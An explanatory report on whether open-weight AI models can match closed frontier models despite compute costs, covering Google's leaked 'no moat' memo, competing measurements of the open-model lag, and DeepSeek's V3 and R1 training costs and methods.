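# The compute moat claim: whether open-weight AI models can match the frontier

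## What is the compute moat claim, and what did Google's leaked memo say against it?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run, because its developer has released its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. The developer may keep the training data and code private. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and outsiders use it through an app or a paid programming interface, if at all. The frontier is the highest capability that any publicly available model has reached at a given date. Closed models are at the frontier today. The compute moat claim is that they will stay there, because the computing power behind a frontier model costs more than anyone who gives models away can afford.

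Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are sums and multiplications. The term "moat" comes from investing, where Warren Buffett compared good businesses to castles that need moats to keep competitors out. Daniel (2023), in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory*, lists the usual kinds as size that lowers costs, patents, a strong brand, and a high cost of entry. A compute moat would be a high cost of entry. Buffett cared most about how long an advantage lasts, so a lead that rivals can erase every year would not be a moat in his sense.

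### The argument and its premises

The claim rests on an argument in four steps:

1. A model's capability rises with the compute that its developer spends on training.
2. The cost of frontier compute grows so fast that few organizations can pay it.
3. Those organizations raise the money by selling access to their models, so they will not give the weights away.
4. Developers of open-weight models therefore train with less compute, and their models stay behind.

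There is good statistical evidence for the first step. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) related the scores of 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to training compute, release date and developer. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025. Ten times more compute raised the log-odds of the score by 0.79, enough to lift a model from 50% to about 69%. Compute explained only about a third of the variation in scores across the whole sample, but 80 to 90% at the frontier, which is what the claim is about. The compute figures are estimates based on six operations per parameter per word fragment of training text, and they leave out the experiments that precede a model's final training run.

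The standard history of costs comes from Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. They charged each final training run for its electricity and for the value its chips lost while the run used them. Chips lose value because better ones arrive, at a rate the team put at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or about 28%. For hardware, this gives

cost ≈ value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

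where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. By this method GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost about $40 million to train. Buying the hardware outright would have cost about $800 million, a better guide to what a newcomer without a landlord would face. Over 41 frontier models the cost of the final run rose 2.4 times a year from 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), a trend that leads to a billion-dollar run by the start of 2027.

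Laboratories now spend far more than that in total. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *The finances of AI*, a running collection of estimates from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. These sums are not comparable with the $40 million for GPT-4 because they also include the compute used to serve customers. However, most of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving users, as Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

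Anthropic spent 58% of its $17 billion revenue on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures in Dina (2026), *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) puts the cost of what the leading laboratories plan to build at tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their current profits, so they also need investors who believe in future sales. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms, several of which publish weights, earn about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue.

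The third step is still the weakest. A company with another source of income can pay for compute and give the resulting model away, as Meta did for years with its advertising revenue. The fourth step has a gap too, because the compute needed to reach a given level of capability changes over time. Mertens and colleagues tracked the smallest model from a major developer that scored at least 15% on MMLU-Pro after a correction for guessing, and found that the compute used for such a model fell 50-fold over their sample period.

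That last finding makes it important to define "behind", since people use the claim in three senses. Some mean that open models will never reach a given level of capability, such as that of the best closed model of 2026. One open-weight model at that level would refute them, and falling compute requirements make such a model likely eventually. Others make the weaker claim that open models reach every level, but always later than closed ones. An open model would refute this by matching the frontier on the day of its release. If this second claim is right and the delay is a steady few months, it protects a company only if customers will pay extra for earlier access. Still others claim that the gap also keeps growing, as it might if closed laboratories keep increasing their spending faster than everyone else. Only a series of measurements over several years can settle that.

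### The memo

In early April 2023, Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated a document inside the company titled "We have no moat. And neither does OpenAI." Patel and Ahmad (2023) made it public on May 4 in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, published by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI. They got the document from an anonymous person on a public Discord server and verified that it was authentic.

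Sernau's account starts with LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters that Meta announced on February 24, 2023. Meta published the code but not the weights. Someone leaked the weights within about a week, giving outsiders their first really capable model to work on. Meta had not trained it to follow instructions or hold a conversation. By mid-March, a Stanford group had trained a version to follow instructions, called Alpaca, and a programmer had repeated the work within hours on a single gaming graphics card. Days later, LLaMA was running on a MacBook.

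Much of this speed came from low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so the computer must hold the model and a correction of the same size. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and learns a compressed correction. For example, a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA writes the correction as a product BA, where B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Training adjusts only the 65,536 numbers in B and A, 256 times fewer than in W, and the tuned model uses W + BA. The reduction is greater when W is larger or when B and A are thinner; Sernau cited a factor of up to several thousand. The drawback is that a product of this shape can express only changes of rank 8 or less.

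Sernau emphasized that such corrections stack. One person can add instruction-following, another dialogue, and another tool use, and the sum of many low-rank corrections can have a high rank. Each correction costs around $100 and takes less than a day. A company that retrains a giant model from scratch loses all these additions. He concluded that "giant models are slowing us down" and that small models, improved quickly by many people, would overtake large ones in the long run.

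Sernau's main example was Vicuna, which a group from several universities made by tuning the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Training cost $300. The memo included a chart of the scores OpenAI's GPT-4 gave each model's answers, with ChatGPT set at 100%. *Leaked Google document* (Willison, 2023) lists the scores. LLaMA got 68%, Alpaca got 76% two weeks later, and Vicuna got 92% a week after that. Google's chatbot, Bard, got 93%. Sernau called the grading method "suspect" but thought the improvement was real.

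He concluded that Google had "no secret sauce" because its researchers kept leaving for competitors and took what they knew with them. People would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good. Meta would gain most, since outsiders were improving its architecture for free, and open models would eventually surpass OpenAI unless it changed course. Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog on language models, inferred that the ability to train large models on expensive hardware was much less of an advantage than people had thought.

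This argument leaves out the cost of training the base model. LoRA corrects a model that somebody has already trained. The $300 for Vicuna paid for the correction, BA or its equivalent, but Meta had already paid to train the original weights, W.

### The replies

Patel and Ahmad wrote above the memo that they disagreed with it, as did other researchers they had asked. SemiAnalysis gave its reasons that August in *Google Gemini Eats The World* (Patel and Nishball, 2023), which divided the field into the "GPU-rich," a handful of firms with more than 20,000 of Nvidia's leading chips, and the "GPU-poor," which included nearly all startups and open-source researchers. The article argued that the GPU-poor were wasting their time tuning small models on the outputs of large ones and competing on leaderboards that rewarded style over accuracy. They also depended on open models from Meta, which was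 already one of the richest owners of compute and, according to the article, would soon own the second-largest stock of Nvidia's H100 chips in the world.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told The Verge in July 2023 that he believed the memo was real but disagreed with its conclusions, according to Roth, in *That Google memo about having 'no moat' in AI was real*. He had not read the memo in detail. He pointed to Google's record of research breakthroughs and expected it to continue. Because this argument relies on research rather than compute, it doesn't support the compute moat claim.

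A better answer came later in May 2023, when a team at Berkeley tested whether cheap tuning on ChatGPT's outputs closes the gap. Seven of the eight researchers had worked on Koala, a $100 model that Sernau had listed among his evidence. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), the team tuned three models, the largest a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens (word fragments) of ChatGPT's answers collected from public sources. About 70 crowd workers then compared the tuned models' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the best tuned model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

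The gain disappeared on tests with right and wrong answers. Broad imitation did not improve scores on MMLU (school and professional exam questions), HumanEval (programming) or Natural Questions (facts from Wikipedia). The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's score on Natural Questions fell from 20% before tuning to 15% after, compared with 31% for ChatGPT. Using a larger base model improved results, but adding more imitation data did not.

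The crowd workers had been judging style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, plain LLaMA also gave a list 13% of the time, and the most heavily tuned imitator did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. Tuning also raised the share of answers in an authoritative tone from 57% to 98%. A worker with no expertise and little time sees a confident, orderly reply and misses its errors. GPT-4 made the same mistake when the team used it as a judge, which undermines the chart that had impressed Sernau.

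Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets its knowledge from its original training, and that later training on a thousandth as much data cannot replace it. They thought firms could defend a lead built with compute, data or better algorithms, but not one built by tuning someone else's model. However, they tried only simple imitation, on base models that were small even then. Narrow imitation worked well, with 6,000 synthetic examples in the style of Natural Questions raising the same LLaMA's score from 20% to 27%. They also expected imitation to be useful to a developer who already had a strong base model, as a cheap substitute for hiring people to write training examples.

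### How the predictions turned out

Customers did pay for Anthropic's models. The company's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in the year to September 2026, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*. Sernau's forecast applied only if free models were of comparable quality, so one could still defend its literal wording by arguing that they were never quite good enough. But OpenAI is still at the frontier, and giant models did not slow it down. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, compute accounts for 88% of the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top model in the last part of their sample.

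Sernau's "no secret sauce" claim was roughly right at the frontier, where private technique explains little of the difference between models. But compute, which he had written off, does explain the differences. Among smaller models, where he expected ideas to flow freely, Mertens and colleagues found some developers up to 61 times more efficient than others. That advantage need not all be secret, because they count good datasets and the use of stronger models as teachers among a company's techniques. Sernau was right that small models deserved more attention than Google was giving them.

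He was also right that open models would stay close. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open model on hacking skills in October 2026, GLM-5.3, trailed the closed frontier by six to seven months. But GLM-5.3 came from Z.ai, a Chinese company that trains its own models, and the other strong open families of recent years, such as DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen, also came from companies with large clusters and full training runs. Hobbyists with laptops did not produce these models, and Meta's architecture did not become the base on which everyone else built. The current dispute is therefore between companies that all pay for compute, though some have much less of it than others.

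## How far behind are open-weight models, and how is the lag measured?

Measurements from 2026 put the best open-weight models two to ten months behind the best closed ones. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. Estimates vary partly because open models are further behind in some skills than in others, and partly because researchers measure the lag differently. They must choose which tests define the level, which closed model to measure from, and when an open model counts as having caught up. These choices can even determine whether the lag appears to grow or shrink, which matters for the version of the compute moat claim that says closed laboratories keep pulling further ahead.

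### Epoch AI's estimates

In November 2024, Epoch AI researchers estimated that open models were about a year behind closed ones, TIME reported. In October 2025, Epoch AI announced that the lag had averaged about three months since January 2023. Its calculation gave 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3. For January to May 2026, it found an average lag of four months. In October 2026, it reported a lag of six to seven months, but only for hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a spatial reasoning test in which models reason from photos about how to assemble IKEA furniture. Open models were behind by about as much on that test.

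The estimates of one year and 3.5 months are not comparable, so the difference between them does not show that the lag collapsed. The 2024 report used scores on individual benchmarks and training compute, while the 2025 estimate used a new index that combines many benchmarks. The periods also overlap, since the 2025 average includes nearly two years that the 2024 report had already covered. If open models had been a year behind for all of that time, an average of 3.5 months over the whole period would be almost impossible.

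### How the index turns scores into months

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. It works like the scoring of an exam whose questions vary in difficulty. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get half marks. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. The scale has no natural unit, so two models fix it: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is at 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, is at 150.

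For its 2026 estimate, Epoch AI turned these scores into a lag in four steps:

1. For each day from January 1 to May 28, take the open-weight model with the highest ECI so far.
2. Go back through the record of leading models and find the latest date on which the leader was not significantly better than that open model.
3. Count the days since that date.
4. Average the result over all the days.

The second step needs a significance test because every ECI is an estimate. The researchers used a bootstrap, in which they redrew the whole set of benchmark scores at random, so that some scores dropped out and others counted more than once, and then refitted the index. Each redraw gave every model a slightly different ECI. If the open model beat an old leader in at least 5% of the redraws, they counted it as having caught up.

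That rule favors open models. An open model that scores lower than an earlier leading closed model in 94 of 100 redraws still counts as its equal, so the researchers can match it with a somewhat better, newer closed model, which shortens the measured lag. When they required the open model's ECI to be higher outright, the average lag rose from four months to six.

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026, and it has an ECI of 151.60. The leading closed models of the previous summer and fall scored slightly lower, with GPT-5 at 150.00 and GPT-5 Pro, from October 2025, at 150.21. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025, has an ECI of 153.45 and was the first model with an ECI to pass 151.60, though a few earlier closed models have no ECI. On these scores, Kimi K2.6 was 153 days, or about five months, behind.

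However, Gemini 3 Pro leads Kimi K2.6 by less than two points, and the uncertainty range around each score is more than ten points wide. Under the 5% rule, the two models might well count as tied, and the lag would then be measured from the release of the first clearly better closed model. For example, if Kimi K2.6 tied with every leader before GPT-5.3 Codex (155.89), released on February 5, 2026, its lag would be less than two and a half months.

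### Months, points and the direction of time

The gap in points, which is the difference between the best overall score and the best open score on a given day, is simpler to measure because it needs no rule about ties. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points for early 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Readers may therefore take an 8-point gap to mean a delay longer than four months.

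The same gap in points can also mean different lags, depending on how fast the frontier was moving. On January 1, 2026, the best open model in the table was DeepSeek-V3.2, 7.7 points behind GPT-5.2 Pro. On April 23, it was Kimi K2.6, 7.8 points behind the new GPT-5.5 Pro. The lag on plain scores was eight and a half months in January, because OpenAI's o3 had passed DeepSeek-V3.2's score in April 2025, but only five months in April. The closed frontier rose by about three points between April and October 2025, then jumped by another three when Gemini 3 Pro came out.

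Two governments have described the same open model, GLM-5.2, in these different ways. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. Both findings can be true if the frontier advanced a lot in those few months.

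All of these lags measure how long ago the closed frontier was where the best open models are now. A customer deciding whether to pay for a closed model may care more about when open models will reach today's frontier. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and Epoch AI counted DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with it about 14 months later, a lag that nobody could have measured in 2023.

Averaging the leads of recent closed models underestimates the typical lead. A lead's length is known only once an open model has caught up, and among recent models only the short leads have ended. Looking back from each open release to the closed model it matches avoids this bias, but it gives no forecast.

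### Measurements that disagree

Ihle (2026) compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Eight were private, with unpublished questions that developers cannot easily train on. He marked levels on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured how long the first open model took to cross each level after the first closed one had. This gave about 110 measurements. Some benchmarks lacked results for important models, so Claude Opus 4.7 judged which crossings were believable. Humans overruled it in some cases, always to include more crossings.

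In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis divided the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. They argued that every benchmark is useful only for a limited time, because developers improve on it until it no longer separates good models from bad. They therefore picked new tests for each era, set the best result on each test to 100, and averaged the scores. Then they measured how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each era.

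Raschka (2026) measured the lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* with a single index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each major open model, he calculated the time between the first day a public closed model had the same score or better and the day the open model's weights came out. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online tracker, used a similar method in June 2026 with another of the firm's indexes.

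| Source | Tests | Recent lag | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule | Slightly up from 3 months |
| Ihle, May 2026 | 8 private and 9 public benchmarks | 8–10 months on private tests, 4–6 on public ones | Growing since January 2025 |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2–3.5 months | Shrinking since December 2024 |
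| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | A new set for each era | 4.8–6 months | Halving with each era |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 64 days at release for the best open model | No steady trend |

Estimates of the lag for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released on July 23, 2024, range from zero to about 16 months. According to the Epoch AI report that TIME covered, the model took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. Raschka put it 71 days behind, which is the time since OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis rated it on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model when Llama 3.1 came out, which makes the lag zero.

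These results conflict less than they seem to. As Cloutier and colleagues point out, OpenAI spent that period making GPT-4 cheaper and faster rather than smarter, so the frontier rose slowly. Llama 3.1 405B reached this plateau 16 months after it began and about two months after GPT-4o's release. A small difference in score, or in the choice of closed model, therefore moves the lag's starting date by a year. The tie with Claude 3.5 Sonnet also bears on the claim that open models always come later, because within the margin of error an open model was at the frontier for about seven weeks, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

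### Is the lag growing or shrinking?

The choice of starting date explains much of the dispute over whether open-weight models are catching up. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3, released on December 26, 2024, and then shrank. Ihle found that the gap was smallest around DeepSeek-R1, released 25 days later on January 20, 2025, and that it grew after that.

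The halving that Cloutier and colleagues describe depends on which closed model marks the start of each era. In the reasoning era, open models took 8.5 months to match the first model of OpenAI's o1 series. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, close to half. But GPT-5.2, released less than three weeks after Opus 4.5, scored higher on the same tests, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass it, a fall of less than a third from 8.5 months. Three eras are also very few points for a trend, and the method measures only how long open models took to match the first leader. When Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, the best closed model was already six ECI points ahead of it.

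The increase in Epoch AI's estimate, from 3.5 months to four, is well inside the confidence interval of the earlier figure. The two calculations also differ, since the first averaged the lag over levels of capability and the second over days. AISI found that the lag in hacking skills, which was between six and ten months during most of 2025, has since narrowed. Of these results, only Ihle's shows substantial growth in the lag, and it covers about 16 months, so the evidence that the gap keeps widening is weak.

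Assuming that the gap will close would be just as rash. In June 2026, Doubleword's company blog post *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) drew a straight line through one Artificial Analysis index and projected that the lag would reach zero on that date. The forecast was tongue in cheek. Doubleword warned that a single benchmark gives an incomplete picture of what models can do, and it repeated the exercise on 18 of Artificial Analysis's benchmarks.

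By Raschka's count, the best open-weight model on December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the frontier. It scored 337 on the Progress Index, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September. The top model overall, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind the frontier, almost three months further back than Moonshot's Chinese model.

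Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. A model's lag grows by one day every day until a better open model replaces it. Figures taken on release days, like most of Raschka's, therefore make open models look closer to the frontier than a daily average like Epoch AI's would.

### Biases in both directions

Training towards public tests makes the lag look shorter than it is. A developer can let published questions into the training data, or have the model practice on tasks that closely resemble them. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, presumes that the leading Chinese open laboratories focus slightly more on benchmarks than the closed American ones because they want to appear close behind, but he thinks it would be naive to attribute their success to this alone. He gives WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems,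 and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, as examples of tests on which open models are very far behind. Epoch AI likewise warns that its four-month estimate of the lag may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

Cloutier and colleagues reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on the tests they chose, but that SemiAnalysis staff still preferred Fable for their work. They attributed this partly to the products Anthropic had built around Fable, such as its coding tool.

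The lag Ihle measures is almost twice as long on private tests as on public ones, but training on the test may not explain all of the difference. All three of his reasoning benchmarks are private, so open models may also be weaker at reasoning. Closed laboratories can also have access to problems from private tests. OpenAI has had access to problems from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, which could have helped its models reach high scores early.

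Faulty hosting makes the lag look longer than it is. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid a Chinese developer's own service and use another company that runs the open model and promises to store nothing. Such companies sometimes set a model up badly, which lowers its scores in ways that are hard to detect. This affects private tests most, so it could account for some of the difference between private and public test results.

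Missing scores can also make the gap look too large. Epoch AI cautioned in 2025 that its latest estimate of the gap was probably too high because several new open models had been tested on too few benchmarks to get a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released on April 24, 2026, still had no ECI score in the table used for the May estimate. Closed models are usually tested on more of the benchmarks, and when more models are tested on a benchmark, it is more likely that one of them will reach a given level early by luck.

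Laboratories also finish closed models long before outsiders can use them. According to Cloutier and colleagues, 218 days passed between the end of training for OpenAI's GPT-4 and its release. They assumed that Anthropic finished its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the release of Fable. They argued that because GPT-4's delay was longer, extra safety testing at closed laboratories cannot explain why open models now seem to catch up faster.

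Measuring the lag from public release understates the closed laboratories' lead, because they can use their models internally before releasing them. Amazon Ergo's weights came out on December 1, 175 days after the public release of Claude Fable 5. If Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5 in mid-February, Ergo was about 289 days behind what the company could use internally.

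## What did DeepSeek's 2025 releases show about the cost of catching up?

DeepSeek showed that a laboratory could come within months of the frontier with roughly a tenth of the compute in its final training run. The $6 million figure that made the company famous covers a single training run but not the research behind it, so it understates the cost of catching up.

The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer spun off DeepSeek in May 2023. The company released V3, a general language model, on December 26, 2024, and R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on January 20, 2025. It updated R1 on May 28 and released V3.2 on December 1, according to the release list on its website (DeepSeek, 2026). All four have open weights.

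Investors paid little attention to V3, but Nvidia's share price fell by about 17% a week after R1's release. The reasoning was that AI companies would buy fewer chips if good models needed so few. DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's App Store at about the same time, NBC DFW reported. In his January 29 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a well-known reply to the excitement, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's shares baffling.

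### Where V3's savings came from

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token. It is a mixture of experts, which means that most of its layers contain many small subnetworks ("experts") that take turns. V3 has 256 of them in each such layer, plus one that processes every token. The layer scores the 256 for each token, runs the eight with the highest scores and adds up their weighted outputs. The others do no work on that token. Training compute depends on the parameters in use, at about six operations per parameter per token, and DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

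6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Running every parameter on every token would have taken 18 times as much.

It is hard to keep all the experts busy. If a layer keeps choosing the same few, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually penalize uneven use during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a gentler method, which adds an adjustable number to each expert's score when choosing among them. After every training step, the method lowers that number for overloaded experts and raises it for idle ones. Google had already used the basic design, a mixture of experts, for translation in 2020, as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) points out.

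DeepSeek also did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles their speed. The 8-bit format covers a narrow range, so scaling a set of numbers to fit one extreme value can round the small ones to zero. DeepSeek therefore used a separate scale for each group of 128 activations (the numbers passing through the model) and each 128-by-128 block of weights, and kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result. American laboratories had been training with 8-bit numbers for some time, according to the SemiAnalysis article *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025).

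V3's third saving is in memory. A language model stores data about every earlier token in a text so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. V3 compresses this data and reconstructs what it needs, which cuts the memory used by about 93%, according to Patel and colleagues. This mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run, so it explains DeepSeek's low prices better than its low training cost.

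### What the $5.576 million paid for

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. The H800 computes as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly, because Nvidia designed it to comply with US export rules. The main training took 2.664 million chip-hours, extending the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. The total was 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

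DeepSeek said in the same report that this sum excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It probably also excludes the cost of an early R1-type model whose reasoning DeepSeek used to train V3, since 5,000 chip-hours would not have been enough to train one.

DeepSeek's figure for the cost of the run itself holds up, though some people suspected it was too low. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard scaling formulas to V3's size and data and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* calculated that the chips achieved only about 23% of their theoretical speed, which suggests the run was, if anything, expensive for a model of this design. The model's experts sit on different chips, and moving data between them takes so long that DeepSeek had to write special software to keep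 the chips computing during transfers.

The misreading began when people compared this one run with everything American companies spend. Willison had written, accurately enough, that one could now train a model that was frontier-class by 2024 standards for less than $6 million. Bank of America called DeepSeek's figure "misleading" because it left out research and experiments, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Patel and colleagues likened citing the figure to quoting the price of one part as the cost of the whole product.

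Outside analysts estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, which it shared with High-Flyer. They believed that these included about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and that DeepSeek had ordered many more of the weaker H20s. They estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate. If they were right, the V3 run used about 4% of the chips. The H100 figure is the most doubtful part of these estimates, because the US had never allowed H100 sales to China and Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work complied with the export rules.

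### How R1 learned to reason

R1 started from V3's base model. DeepSeek first made an experimental version, R1-Zero, using only reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training reinforces the ones that earn a reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question.
2. A program checks each answer, by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running code against tests, and gives a reward.
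3. Each answer gets a score equal to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely, with a limit on how far the model can move in one step.

For example, suppose that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If four of the 16 answers are right, each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds some of the time, and DeepSeek could train R1 cheaply only because it had already paid for V3.

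R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% without any human examples of reasoning. Its answers grew longer, and it checked its work more often. But its answers sometimes mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with a few thousand readable examples and alternated reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning.

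DeepSeek disclosed the cost of training R1 only in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper. R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800 chips, and R1 took about 80 more. Including the preparation of training examples, the total was 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That total excludes the cost of V3, as The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* noted, and the trial runs that DeepSeek did with a smaller model on older A100 chips.

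In January, Epoch AI had estimated the cost at about $1 million. It assumed that the model wrote 65,536 answers per training step, as in DeepSeek's earlier work, but the real number was 512. Over all of R1-Zero's training, that comes to about 5 million answers, a hundredth of what Epoch AI had assumed. The actual cost was below the estimate by a much smaller factor, so the chips must have run far less efficiently than in V3's training. Patel and colleagues had suspected that DeepSeek kept quiet about R1's compute because disclosing it would reveal that the company had more chips than people believed. The published figures don't support that, at least for the final runs.

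### Comparing like with like

V3's $5.576 million is comparable only with the cost of other companies' final training runs. Willison pointed out that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as V3, to train on about the same amount of text. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token, which is also 11 times the 37 billion that V3 uses. V3's mixture-of-experts design therefore accounts for nearly all of the difference in chip-hours. The chips did about as many useful operations per hour in both runs, which suggests that V3's 8-bit arithmetic only made up for the time it lost moving data between experts.

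Llama was an expensive model for what it could do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Amodei considered better than V3, cost "a few $10M's" to train, perhaps four to eight times as much as V3. For the reasoning models, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts training compute at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1 and 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1. The o1 figure is a guess that assumes OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for the reasoning stage.

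R1 came close to o1 in quality. DeepSeek reported scores for both on 11 benchmarks, and o1 scored higher on six. But R1 cost $2.20 per million output tokens, while o1 cost $60. Epoch AI attributed most of this gap to OpenAI's profit margin, though many people took it as further proof of DeepSeek's efficiency. Patel and colleagues thought that DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers, and noted that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model a month before R1.

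### Two interpretations

The simplest interpretation is that the compute moat is weak, because ten times the compute gives a lead of only a few months. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quoted, wrote that models as good as V3 were supposed to need clusters of around 16,000 chips, but DeepSeek used 2,048. DeepSeek then matched o1 about four months after OpenAI first showed a version of that model.

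Amodei accepted V3's quality and cost but said neither was surprising. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. A model as good as Sonnet should therefore have cost three to four times less by the end of 2024. V3 was somewhat worse than Sonnet, which he estimated would lower the cost by another factor of two, so a cost about eight times lower than Sonnet's would have been normal.

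For V3 to lie exactly on that trend, Sonnet must have cost about $45 million, which fits "a few $10M's". But this result depends on Amodei's guess of a fourfold improvement a year. The only measurement he cites from his own work, from 2020, is a 1.68-fold improvement a year from better algorithms alone. At that rate, V3 should have been only about three times cheaper than Sonnet, and DeepSeek would have been well ahead of the trend. Mertens and colleagues found a 50-fold fall over less than two and a half years, or about fivefold a year, which supports Amodei's guess, though they measured it on much weaker models.

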